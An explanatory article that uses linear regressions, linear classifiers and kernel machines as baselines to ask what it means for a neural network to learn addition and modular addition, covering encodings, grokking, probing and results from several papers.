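# Do neural networks really learn arithmetic? What linear and shallow baselines can show

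## What does it mean to say that a network has learned arithmetic?

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small steps of multiplying and adding. The multipliers, called weights, usually start out random. A training procedure then runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. Arithmetic is convenient for studying what training produces because every sum has exactly one right answer, experimenters can generate unlimited examples, and the column method taught in school is a clear example of a general procedure for adding. Some researchers train small networks only on sums. Others study large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next piece of a text and pick up arithmetic in the process.

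Researchers repeatedly find that a linear regression gives the same answers as a network trained on the same addition examples, which makes it puzzling to say that the network has learned addition. A linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, say *ua* + *vb* + *c*, so it computes *a* + *b* once fitting finds *u* = 1, *v* = 1 and *c* = 0. In one task from *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), which proposes network components designed for arithmetic, a network sees ten handwritten digits in a row and must give their total, which the paper labels "a linear regression". The difficulty of that task lies mostly in reading the handwriting.

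### Two conclusions that do not follow

The regression is a baseline, a simpler model (or an untrained network) given the same task to see how much success needs no further explanation. When it succeeds, we learn that these inputs, written in this way, allow a simple method of getting the answer, but we don't learn which method the network used. The result therefore doesn't show that the network's success was trivial and that talk of learning was exaggerated. It also doesn't show that the network must have found the same pattern because it is far more powerful than the regression.

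Research on language has treated this point most carefully. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither. Models that see only the hypothesis do better than chance, because the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues in their choice of words. This doesn't show that models given both sentences also rely on the clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, explain why with a thought experiment. A person who learns the task from examples that make cheating possible has to cheat if the premise is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly if shown both sentences. They therefore call strong baselines "agnostic warning signs". Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness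 to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, argue that the baseline is "a different model", and that its score shows only that the partial input contains predictive information. They add that models with the full input do sometimes rely on the clues, depending on the task and the data, so the warning can be justified.

The comparison with arithmetic is not exact. A hypothesis-only model receives too little of the input to do its task properly, so its success always indicates a flaw in the data. A linear regression with both weights equal to 1 receives both numbers and adds them, which is a legitimate solution. For plain addition, the deflationary conclusion should therefore be that the network may well have learned to add, but that adding numbers in that form is easy to learn.

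*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses a scavenger hunt to explain why researchers prefer simple tools for reading a network's internal states. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can. Applied to baselines, the analogy shows only that a network could solve a task the way a simpler model does. It doesn't show that the network does so, just as an adult who finds the prize may have searched every room or asked a friend instead of following the clues.

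A baseline's failure does not settle whether a network has learned arithmetic either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) warns that a poor baseline score can hide trivial patterns that only a model with the full input can exploit. Likewise, when a linear model cannot do a sum, the network may still have done it by some other simple shortcut. If a baseline succeeds, one can no longer argue that the network must contain something elaborate because nothing simple would work. The claim that it does contain something elaborate then needs separate evidence.

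### Four things that "learned" can mean

People disagree partly about what "learned" means. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the capacity itself, from performance on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with one student who lacks the knowledge but passes by cheating, and another who has the knowledge but fails from anxiety. For language models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that passing a single test does not establish a capacity and failing it does not disprove one, since a wrong answer may come from the wording of the question or from how the model tokenizes its input. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This definition accounts for the anxious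 student, but it doesn't settle whether networks really learn arithmetic, because a linear regression also reliably succeeds at adding. People who say that a network has "genuinely learned" arithmetic mean more than reliable success. They could mean at least four things, each of which has a rival explanation to address.

People who say that a network has learned arithmetic may mean that the task was hard enough to count, meaning it needed more than a linear map. The rival explanation is that the encoding, the form in which the numbers reach the network, made the task easy. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, point out that an ordinary network can learn to sum two numbers, while summing strings of symbols is trickier. Between 1 + 126 = 127 and 1 + 127 = 128, the second number and the answer each increase by one. In binary, the second number changes in a single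 digit, from 1111110 to 1111111, but the answer changes in all eight, from 01111111 to 10000000. Another common encoding, called one-hot, writes a number as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position that stands for it. Among the digits 0 to 9, the digit 3 becomes 0001000000. This list doesn't show that 3 is next to 4, but a weighted sum with the weights 0 to 9, in order, recovers the value.

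Many networks choose among possible answers instead of producing a quantity, and the matching baseline for them is a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum plus a constant for each answer and picks the answer with the highest score. For example, if *a* and *b* can each be 0 or 1, a linear classifier can add them correctly in all four cases by giving the answer 0 a score of 0.5 − *a* − *b*, the answer 1 a score of 0, and the answer 2 a score of *a* + *b* − 1.5.

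A network can also have a hidden layer, a set of intermediate numbers between input and output. Each is a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function, most commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Two such units are enough to find the carry when adding two digits *a* and *b*. The first computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 9) and the second max(0, *a* + *b* − 10). The first minus the second is 0 for every total up to 9 and 1 for every total from 10 upwards. For 7 + 5 it is 3 − 2 = 1. Subtracting ten times this difference from *a* + *b* gives the digit to write down, here 12 − 10 = 2. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* equals that digit for every pair. Whether a linear model can compute a sum depends as much on the encoding as on the sum, so the test is to give a linear model exactly the encoding that the network had, and then to try the network on other encodings.

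A second meaning is that the ability came from training rather than from the architecture, the fixed wiring that a designer chose beforehand. The architecture can contribute a lot. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are the pieces of a text. "3 + 4 =" has four of them. Attention layers move information between positions, so the position of the equals sign can gather information from the positions of the 3 and the 4. Other layers then process each position separately, and the last step scores every possible next token, of which 7 should score highest. None of this layout is learned from examples. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, discusses an analogous case from astronomy, a learning system that predicts the position of Mars in the sky and has Kepler's geometry built in, so that training only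 picks the ellipse. Freeborn asks how much credit belongs to the learned parameters and how much to the "hand-built scaffold", and leaves the answer open.

In a 2026 challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, Papailiopoulos lists models with trained weights separately from models whose builders worked out the weights analytically. The analytic models prove that the architecture can represent addition but leave open whether training would find it. The rules also forbid input formats that encode the answer and surrounding code that pairs up digits or passes carries, because then the code would be solving the problem. To check a trained network, researchers usually leave most or all of its weights at their random starting values, train at most a final layer, and see how much of the ability remains.

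Other people mean that the network can also do sums it wasn't trained on. To test this, experimenters split their examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they hold back. A common task is modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number *p*, as hours do on a clock. With *p* = 12, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2. Freeborn uses *p* = 113, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and puts 60% of them in the training set.

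A network that answers sums correctly may have memorised the answers instead of learning arithmetic. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. A network may also answer every training sum correctly early on, fail on most of the held-back sums for thousands more rounds of training, and then abruptly improve on them. Researchers call this late rise in test accuracy grokking, and many interpret it as a shift from memorising answers to using a rule.

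Success on unseen sums is evidence that a network has learned arithmetic, but people tend to infer too much from it. *Performing Arithmetic Using a Neural Network Trained on Digit Permutation Pairs* (2019) describes a network that is given pictures of two digits side by side and outputs their sum. From its results on digit pairs absent from training, the paper concludes that the network had learned addition and not just a label for each picture. These results are evidence against memorisation of the pictures, but they do not show whether the network needed anything more than a weighted sum once it had recognised the digits.

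Shortcuts are harder to rule out than lookup tables. A network that ignores carries gets 23 + 45 right but answers 62 to 27 + 45, and a test set with few carries would barely reveal the error. The held-back sums therefore have to include some that the suspected shortcut gets wrong. As a further control, Maltoni and Ferrara replace the answers in the training set with random ones. The network can then only memorise, because there is no rule to find, and its performance shows how hard memorising is.

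The strongest claim is that the network internally carries out a general procedure. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use "principled understanding" for a model that no longer relies on memorised cases and has a procedure that yields the right output for a whole class of inputs. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, consider whether language models use something between a table and a procedure, namely a collection of heuristics. A heuristic favours the right answer on some inputs without being a general method, for example "if both numbers are even, so is the answer". Maltoni and Ferrara also urge care with the word "algorithm". A procedure is always general over some range, and a network that adds correctly at one modulus, using a numerical approximation stored in its weights, does not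 carry over to another modulus as a symbolic program would.

Correct answers alone don't show which of these possibilities is true. *Representation in large language models* makes this point with the example of Maha, a driver who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. She arrives home with them, but that doesn't show whether she used a map, tried every road in turn, or kept turning right in a town where that happens to work.

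Researchers therefore look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every sum. In the carry circuit above, they are 3 and 2 for 7 + 5, and 0 and 0 for 4 + 5. A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that an experimenter trains to read some quantity from the activations. Here it would only have to learn that there is a carry whenever the first activation exceeds the second. But if the activations held only copies of the 7 and the 5, a probe could still learn to detect the carry by checking whether the total reaches 10. The probe would then be computing the carry itself. This rival explanation is a particular problem for claims about internal procedures. Even when the probe isn't doing the computation, its success shows only that the quantity can be decoded from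 the activations. As Freeborn stresses, that is a different claim from saying that the network's behaviour depends on the quantity.

Testing whether a network's answer depends on particular activations requires changing them. Ablation removes or overwrites some of them. Setting both carry units to zero makes the circuit give 12 as the digit to write down for 7 + 5, but it still gives 9 for 4 + 5. We would expect errors only on sums with a carry if those units handled carrying. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Nikankin and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". They record one component's activations on the second prompt and insert them while the model processes the first. If the probability of 38 goes up, or that of 158 goes down, the component matters to the answer.

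A system can satisfy some of these four claims and fail others. A linear regression that adds plain numbers learns its weights from data, works on pairs it has never seen and carries out a general procedure. It falls short only because its task requires nothing more than a weighted sum. A hand-coded transformer can also carry out a general procedure and handle unseen pairs, but neither ability comes from training. A network that memorised its sums learned them through training but fails on new ones. A network with a good enough collection of heuristics may answer most unseen sums correctly without following any one procedure for all of them.

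## Which arithmetic tasks can a linear model solve?

The answer depends on the operation and on how the numbers are encoded. If *a* and *b* are entered as magnitudes, so that the number 7 is the input value 7, a linear regression can add them, subtract them with weights 1 and −1, or compute any other fixed weighted sum, such as 3*a* + 2*b*. It can't multiply them, because raising *a* by one always changes a weighted sum by the same amount, but changes the product *ab* by *b*.

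### Ordinary addition

Networks that choose among possible answers often take one-hot inputs. In the setup that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use for modular addition, the numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1 and the network receives two one-hot lists end to end. Its input therefore has 2*p* entries, of which exactly two are 1. A linear classifier has one weight per entry for each possible answer, and only the weights on those two entries count. The score of an answer *s* is therefore a number that depends on *a* plus a number that depends on *b*, which we can write as *u*ₛ(*a*) + *v*ₛ(*b*). (The constant can go into either part.)

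Ordinary addition looks awkward for such a classifier, because the score has to peak at the right answer and fall off on both sides, while weighted sums have no peaks. But the peak only has to appear when we compare answers with each other, and the following scores produce one:

score(*s*) = *s*(*a* + *b*) − *s*²/2

The score is highest for the *s* closest to *a* + *b*. The squared distance between *s* and the true sum is *s*² − 2*s*(*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*)², and multiplying it by −1/2 gives the score above minus (*a* + *b*)²/2. That last term is the same for every *s*, so leaving it out doesn't change which answer scores highest. For 3 + 4, the answers 6, 7 and 8 score 24, 24.5 and 24. The classifier gets 24.5 by adding a weight of 21 for "*a* is 3", a weight of 28 for "*b* is 4" and a constant of −24.5.

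The correct answer always scores exactly one half more than its neighbours. For 300 + 400, 700 scores 245,000, while 699 and 701 each score 244,999.5, so training might take a long time to find weights this precise. But these weights exist, so a network that adds one-hot numbers perfectly has done only what a linear classifier could do.

A linear classifier with one-hot inputs can even multiply, as long as the numbers are positive. It can assign any value to each number, including its logarithm, and log *a* + log *b* is the logarithm of the product. Replacing *s* by log *m* and *a* + *b* by log *a* + log *b* in the formula gives scores that peak at *m* = *ab*. A linear classifier can't multiply if its inputs are magnitudes. It would have to give 12 the highest score for both 2 × 6 and 6 × 2. Each score changes at a constant rate along the line between those two points, so 12 would also have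 the highest score halfway, at 4 × 4, where the answer is 16.

### Addition that wraps round

The smallest case of modular addition is *p* = 2, where 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 give 0, and 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 give 1. This function is XOR, or "exclusive or". *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) gives the standard proof that no linear classifier gets all four cases right and credits the observation to Minsky and Papert.

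Addition on a 12-hour clock contains the same pattern: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 6 = 6, 6 + 0 = 6 and 6 + 6 = 0. For an input *a* + *b*, a linear classifier's score for the answer 0 minus its score for the answer 6 has the form *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*). This difference must be positive for 0 + 0 and 6 + 6, so *f*(0) + *g*(0) + *f*(6) + *g*(6) must be positive. It must be negative for 0 + 6 and 6 + 0, so the same total must also be negative, which means no linear classifier can get all four sums right.

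When *p* is odd, no four cells clash in this way, but a similar argument over the whole table works for every *p*. We can compare two totals over all *p*² cells, one of the scores of the right answers and one of the scores of the answers *k* places too high, wrapping round where necessary. For a fixed *a*, both the right answer and the shifted answer run through every possible answer once as *b* goes from 0 to *p* − 1, so *a* contributes *u*₀(*a*) + *u*₁(*a*) + … + *u*ₚ₋₁(*a*) to each total. Each *b* also contributes equally to both, so the totals are equal. If the right answer scored higher than the shifted answer in every cell, the first total would be larger, so no linear classifier gets the whole table right.

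This argument assumes only that each score is the sum of a term that depends on *a* and a term that depends on *b*. It therefore applies to any encoding that represents the two numbers separately, including magnitudes, binary digits and points on a circle. It does not apply to an encoding with one entry for each pair of numbers, because a linear classifier could then assign the right answer to each pair. Such a classifier would be a lookup table and would not generalize to pairs outside the training set.

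Linear regression predicts modular addition no better than a constant does. Each row of the modular table contains the values 0 to *p* − 1 once, so its average is (*p* − 1)/2 whatever *a* is, and the same holds for each column. The least-squares fit to the full table is therefore the constant (*p* − 1)/2, and its R², the share of variation in the answers that it explains, is 0. For ordinary addition, R² is 1. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) works out the case of XOR, where the fitted value is 1/2 for all four inputs.

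Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier, fails on the full table for the same reason. Every answer occurs equally often in every row and column, so the best fit gives all answers equal scores.

A linear classifier can still do much better than guessing on modular addition. If we use the scores for ordinary addition and allow only the answers 0 to *p* − 1, the classifier is right whenever *a* + *b* < *p*. For *p* = 113, that covers 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs, or 50.4%, against less than 1% for guessing. The proof rules out only a perfect score on the full table, and the two fitting methods don't find this classifier. A training set containing only pairs with *a* + *b* < *p* would allow a perfect linear fit. Anyone who reports that a linear baseline failed on modular addition therefore needs to say which pairs they trained it on and how they fitted it.

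Kumar and Sankaranarayanan define a space that makes it easier to see why the fits fail. It contains every function on the table that depends only on the modular sum and averages to zero, and it has *p* − 1 dimensions. Each of these functions also averages to zero along every row and column, so it has no correlation with any function of the form *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*). For *p* = 113, linear models cover 225 of the table's 12,769 dimensions, and these functions occupy 112 of the others.

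A linear model cannot multiply its inputs together. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) writes one-hot modular addition as a convolution, which requires such products. If *x* and *y* are the one-hot vectors for the numbers *a* and *b*, the output for the answer *l* is the sum of *x*ₛ*y*ₗ₋ₛ over all *s*, with *l* − *s* wrapping round. Each product equals 1 only if *a* is *s* and *b* is *l* − *s*, so multiplication checks both conditions at once. Each hidden unit in the paper's network multiplies a weighted sum of *x* by a weighted sum of *y*. With one unit for each pair of numbers, the network could store the whole addition table, but methods based on waves need far fewer units.

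In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), models see a strip of handwritten digits and must decide whether their total is odd or even, which is addition modulo 2. With a single digit, linear models do nearly as well as a network with one hidden layer. With three digits, the network reaches almost 80% accuracy and the linear models barely beat chance. The single-digit result shows that the linear models did not fail because they couldn't read the handwriting. If the task had asked for the total itself, as in the ten-digit task that *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* labels a linear regression, the models would not have needed to combine the digits in a nonlinear way.

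### Adding in columns

When numbers arrive as digits, ordinary addition contains both kinds of problem. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (Dawes, Segert and colleagues, 2025) describes the school method with two rules. The digit written in each column is the sum of the two digits and the incoming carry, modulo the base. The outgoing carry is 1 if that sum, before the modulo is taken, is at least the base, and 0 otherwise. For 47 + 85, the units give 7 + 5 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 132.

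In 47 + 85, the carry out of the units is a linear threshold, because it is 1 exactly when the units digits add up to at least 10. A linear model can find the carry out of the tens without first computing the carry out of the units, by checking whether 10 × (4 + 8) + (7 + 5), which is 132, reaches 100. The same weighted sum is 99 for 47 + 52, which has no carry out of the tens, and 100 for 47 + 53, which has one. The carry into any position is a single threshold on a weighted sum of all the lower digits, with weights 1, 10, 100 and so on. For ten-digit numbers the largest weight is a billion times the smallest, and a small relative error in it would produce wrong answers for sums where a carry runs through many columns.

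A linear classifier can find only some of the written digits of a sum. The 2 in 132 is 7 + 5 modulo 10, and no linear classifier gets all one hundred pairs of digits right. The 3 is no easier, because finding the tens digit also means adding modulo 10, even when both numbers end in 0 and nothing is carried into the tens. The leading 1 is the last carry, so a linear classifier can find it, and so can a probe that sees only the digits.

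Whether a linear model can solve a task is a poor guide to how quickly a transformer will learn it. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024) prove that an addition algorithm that writes the leading digit first needs every digit of both numbers. If one number is all nines, for instance, changing any digit of the other from 0 to 1 can create a leading 1. An algorithm that starts from the units needs only two digits and a carry at each step. Their transformers learned much faster when the training data gave the answer in reverse, units first. For these networks, which have hidden layers, a small nonlinear step was easier to learn than a function of all the digits at once.

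Carrying 1 is also partly a convention. Dawes and colleagues show that in bases above 2, other carry rules can represent the integers equally well, with different patterns of carries. When they trained networks on these rules, how well a network learned a rule was closely related to the rule's structure. How hard addition is for a network therefore depends on how the numbers are written as well as on the numbers themselves.

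### Does one-hot encoding change the question?

*Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness'*, by Spencer Becker-Kahn, discusses a well-known analysis by Nanda and Lieberum, which found that a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 used sines and cosines. Their summary describes the network as taking *x* and *y* to *x* + *y* modulo 113. Becker-Kahn finds this misleading because the network receives *x* and *y* as one-hot vectors, which represent a number by the position of a signal, rather than as magnitudes. Adding numbers encoded this way amounts to convolving their vectors, and the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, turns convolution into multiplication. On this view, the encoding explains much of why the network used waves.

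Rohin Shah replied that ordinary addition of one-hot numbers is a convolution too. Shah guessed that a network trained on it would convert the one-hot lists back into magnitudes and add those, without using waves, which would make the wrap-round crucial. The evidence was thin, as Shah partly acknowledged. It consisted of a second-hand report about a language model that stored character counts as magnitudes, and a paper whose architecture more or less forced this outcome. Becker-Kahn was puzzled by the distinction, because ordinary addition is the same as modular addition with a modulus too large to reach. If a network is trained "modulo 113" but only on sums up to 112, no sum reaches the modulus. Shah agreed, and said that what matters is whether the training examples wrap round.

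The derivations above support Shah. With the same one-hot inputs and the same 113 answers, a linear classifier handles every pair whose sum is below 113 and fails only when pairs that wrap around are included. Its weights are multiples of *a* and *b*, so they convert positions back into magnitudes, as Shah expected. Another commenter defended one-hot encoding on the related ground that it builds in no relationship between the numbers and leaves a network free to learn an embedding that places them along a line.

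A network can handle the wrap-round in modular addition without using waves. Two hidden units can detect that *a* + *b* has reached 113, just as two units can detect a carry, and subtracting 113 then gives the answer. This solution also works with one-hot inputs. Because a linear model can't solve modular addition, a network needs some nonlinear step, but this doesn't explain why training settles on waves for that step.

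One commenter complained that mathematicians were calling an algorithm obvious nine and a half months after others had published it, and said a prediction would have been more impressive. Becker-Kahn pointed out that, according to Nanda, another researcher had roughly predicted it. Shah's guess about ordinary addition was also a prediction, and later results partly support it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether wave-like structure appears. When an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1000, and circular representations of numbers follow. Ordinary addition can therefore become partly modular because the tokenizer splits the answer.

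Shah's guess fits models trained on ordinary text less well. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three such models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that these models also use wave-like features, although the sums don't wrap around as they would in modular arithmetic. However, these models learned about numbers from far more than sums, and Shah's guess was about networks trained on addition.

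### Filling in the addition table

A linear model that can represent addition still has to find the right weights from examples. Lee and colleagues compared how a transformer and a simpler method, matrix completion, learn addition. They treat the training examples as the known cells of an addition table and the test examples as blanks, which matrix completion fills in. This method relies on the table having low rank. A table has rank 1 if each cell is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, as in a multiplication table. In general, a table's rank is the smallest number of rank-1 tables that add up to it. The addition table has rank 2 because it is the sum of one table that repeats the row number across each row and another that repeats the column number down each column.

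The completion algorithm looks for a two-by-two block of the addition table with three known cells and fills in the fourth. If 20 + 30 = 50, 20 + 31 = 51 and 21 + 30 = 51, then 21 + 31 must be 51 + 51 − 50 = 52. Once the known cells link all the rows and columns, repeating this step fills the whole table. For the numbers from 0 to 99, as few as 199 well-placed sums are enough. Using linear regression to fit a separate value for each one-hot *a* and each one-hot *b* is equivalent.

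However, the published pseudocode uses the wrong rule to fill the fourth cell. It multiplies and divides so that the block's determinant becomes zero, which works for tables of rank 1, but no two-by-two block of an addition table has a determinant of zero. In the example, this rule would give 51 × 51 / 50 = 52.02. The pseudocode also counts a run as a success once every cell is filled, without checking the values. If the experiments followed the pseudocode literally, the reported success rates show when there are enough known cells to fill the table, not when the filled values are correct.

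Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on two-digit addition, giving both the same randomly chosen sums. The transformer was NanoGPT, a small relative of the GPT models with about 10.6 million parameters. They trained it from random weights, and it read numbers one digit at a time. Both methods went from failure to almost perfect accuracy at around 1,500 examples. The comparison shows that a sudden jump in ability, which can look mysterious in a network, can also occur in a method with no hidden layers. It is weaker evidence that the two methods work alike, since their accuracy could rise at the same point for different reasons.

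To check this, Lee and colleagues removed up to 500 numbers, half of those available, entirely from the training data for three-digit addition. Each missing number leaves an empty row and an empty column in the matrix, and matrix completion has no known cells from which to fill them. With 500 numbers removed, completion can't solve the three quarters of all possible sums that involve at least one of them. In another experiment, they withheld only the digit 5 in one position. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on the affected sums, with the answer's digits in the usual order and in reverse.

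| Withheld from training | Usual order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all test sums) | 92.65% | 99.87% |
| 100 numbers | 94.43% | 99.87% |
| 200 numbers | 95.25% | 99.88% |
| 500 numbers | 94.39% | 100.0% |
| 5 in the units | 81.8% | 90.32% |
| 5 in the tens | 83.87% | 91.4% |
| 5 in the hundreds | 85.88% | 94.47% |

Withholding numbers from training didn't reduce the transformer's accuracy, so it wasn't completing a table of whole numbers. In the first version of their paper, Lee and colleagues (2023) conclude that its mechanism is "fundamentally different" from matrix completion. That conclusion is fair but limited, because the two methods also received different encodings. Matrix completion treats 347 as a label unrelated to 346, while the transformer receives the digits 3, 4 and 7, which also appear in other numbers it was trained on. A linear regression on magnitudes would also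 pass the test with withheld numbers, because three suitable sums are enough to determine its two weights and its constant. The result therefore rules out one simple method but leaves open whether another, given the digits, would do as well.

Withholding a digit comes closer to emptying a row of the table that the transformer uses, and it did lower the transformer's accuracy. The transformer still got most of the affected sums right, so it must have used something it learned about the digit 5 in the other positions. The results varied a good deal between runs, by about seven percentage points either way for the units, so the ranking of the three positions is uncertain.

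Low rank cannot explain success on modular addition. The modular addition table has rank *p*, the highest possible for a table of its size, so knowing its rank gives no information about a missing cell. Yet in one experiment by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan with *p* = 31, networks with a single hidden layer rose from zero to above 90% accuracy on pairs they had not seen in training, in all 20 runs.

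## What must a shallow model have to learn modular addition from examples?

A model doesn't need to be deep to learn modular addition. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's experiment, networks with only one hidden layer learned addition modulo 31. Nonlinearity alone isn't enough, though. An ordinary kernel machine is nonlinear and can fit any set of modular sums perfectly, but it gets almost every new sum wrong.

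### How a kernel machine adds

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. Its designer chooses a kernel, a formula that gives any two inputs a similarity score. To fit the machine, a program computes the similarity between every pair of training examples, then solves linear equations for one weight per example so that the weighted sums of similarities equal the known answers. For a new input, the machine multiplies each example's weight by that example's similarity to the input and adds the results. If there are *p* possible answers, it keeps a separate set of weights for each and picks the answer with the largest sum.

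The quadratic kernel, for instance, measures the similarity of two inputs by squaring their dot product. With one-hot inputs, the dot product is the number of positions in which two sums have the same number. The sum 7 + 5 therefore has a similarity of 4 to itself, 1 to 7 + 9, and 0 to both 3 + 4 and 6 + 6, even though 6 + 6 has the same answer.

A kernel machine memorises the training sums and acts as a linear classifier on all the others if its kernel treats all number labels in each position alike. Such a kernel can take into account only whether the first numbers match and whether the second numbers match. If *a* + *b* isn't among the training sums, no training example matches it in both numbers, so the machine's score for each answer is a constant plus a term from the examples that share *a* and a term from the examples that share *b*. A linear classifier with one-hot inputs scores answers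 in the same way, and no linear classifier gets the whole modular table right. For a training sum, the example that matches both numbers adds another term, which lets the machine reproduce the answer.

### How many sums a fixed kernel needs

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves how badly such kernels perform on two versions of modular addition. In the classification version, a model receives *a* and *b* and chooses among *p* answers, so there are *p*² possible examples. In the regression version, it receives three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and should output *p* if *a* + *b* equals *c* modulo *p* and 0 otherwise, so there are *p*³ possible examples.

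Their theorem gives a lower bound on the squared error averaged over all possible examples. If a kernel method treats all labels alike and trains on less than a certain fraction of the possible examples, its expected error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. This fraction is the same for every *p*, so the number of examples a kernel method needs grows as fast as the size of the table.

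The proof uses the symmetry between labels. If we rename the numbers at random, separately for *a*, *b* and the answers, a method that treats all labels alike will do exactly as well on the scrambled table as on the original. Its error on modular addition therefore equals its average error over all scrambled tables, and a kernel method can't do well on most of them. After training on *n* triples, it can output only weighted sums of *n* similarity functions, one per example, so its outputs span at most *n* directions. The scrambled tables all have the same average, and once we subtract it, they spread evenly over (*p* − 1)³ directions. On average, *n* directions capture at most a fraction *n*/(*p* − 1)³ of their variation.

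In the classification version, each example provides the information in *p* triples, because the answer to *a* + *b* determines whether each *c* is correct. With *p* = 113, a kernel method therefore needs at least 6,217 of the 12,769 pairs to capture half of the variation. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) extends this kind of argument to other symmetries and other learning algorithms.

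Symmetry alone doesn't prevent learning. Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that ordinary training of a neural network treats all labels alike if the starting weights are random. But the network can change its hidden units as it trains, so its starting weights don't confine it to a fixed set of directions.

They study a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. A unit with weight *q* for the number *a* and weight *r* for the number *b* computes (*q* + *r*)² = *q*² + 2*qr* + *r*², and the middle term is the kind of product that a linear model can't form. For regression, they prove that if such a network fits the training examples with its largest weight kept small, it will do well on the rest of the addition table. For classification, the guarantee also requires the right answers to score higher than the others by a wide margin relative to the largest weight. They also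 build a perfect solution by hand from waves, with 8*p* hidden units and no weight above 1. The table compares the numbers of training examples, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Version | Possible examples | Kernel that treats labels alike | Quadratic network with small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | *p*³ | *p*³ | *p*² |
| Classification | *p*² | *p*² | *p*^(5/3) |

The share of the table that the network needs therefore shrinks as *p* grows, like 1/*p* for regression and like 1/*p*^(1/3) for classification. The classification share shrinks slowly. For *p* = 113, *p*^(5/3) is about 2,640 pairs, or 21% of the table, and for *p* = 1,009 it is 10%. These percentages omit constant factors, so they show the trend rather than the actual requirements. In their classification experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues trained on twice *p*^(5/3) pairs.

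The lower bound for kernels applies to squared error, and a model with a large squared error can still give the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for accuracy. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) does bound the rate of wrong answers for every learner that treats the answer labels alike, because such a learner can't tell apart answers that never occur in its training set. However, a training set of a few times *p* pairs already includes nearly every answer, so this argument can't show that a kernel needs a fixed share of the *p*² pairs.

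These results about kernels also apply to networks early in training. While gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has moved a wide network's weights only slightly, the output changes almost linearly with the weights, so the network behaves like a kernel machine. Two inputs are similar under its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, if the same small changes to the weights affect both outputs in the same way. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that in the regression version this kernel can fit the training examples perfectly if the network is wide enough, so a network could memorise its training sums without changing its features.

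They then measured the kernel during training. It hardly changed until the network had fitted the training sums, then changed drastically. When they started from smaller weights, the network had to stop behaving like a kernel machine before it could fit the training sums. The delay between training and test accuracy shrank or disappeared, although training took longer. The kernel of a one-layer transformer also changed late. They conclude that networks grok modular addition because the networks begin as kernel machines and start feature learning late, when training changes how they represent their inputs instead of only reweighting fixed features.

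### A kernel machine that learns its features

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, got kernel machines to learn modular addition by updating the kernel between fits. They used an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine, or RFM. It keeps a matrix *M* with one row and one column for each of the 2*p* input entries. Each number in the matrix sets how much a 1 in one entry should count as similar to a 1 in another. At the start, *M* is the identity matrix, so each entry is similar only to itself. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

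1. Fit a kernel machine to the training sums, using *M* to compute similarities.
2. For each training sum, compute how quickly each output would change if each input entry changed slightly. For every two input entries, multiply these rates together, add up the products over all outputs, and average over the training sums. The resulting matrix is the average gradient outer product. It has large values where two entries affect the outputs in the same way.
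3. Take the square root of this matrix as the new *M*. This amounts to transforming the inputs before the next fit.

The algorithm solves the equations for each fit exactly, so its error on the training sums is zero in every round. Despite the word "gradient", it doesn't use gradient descent.

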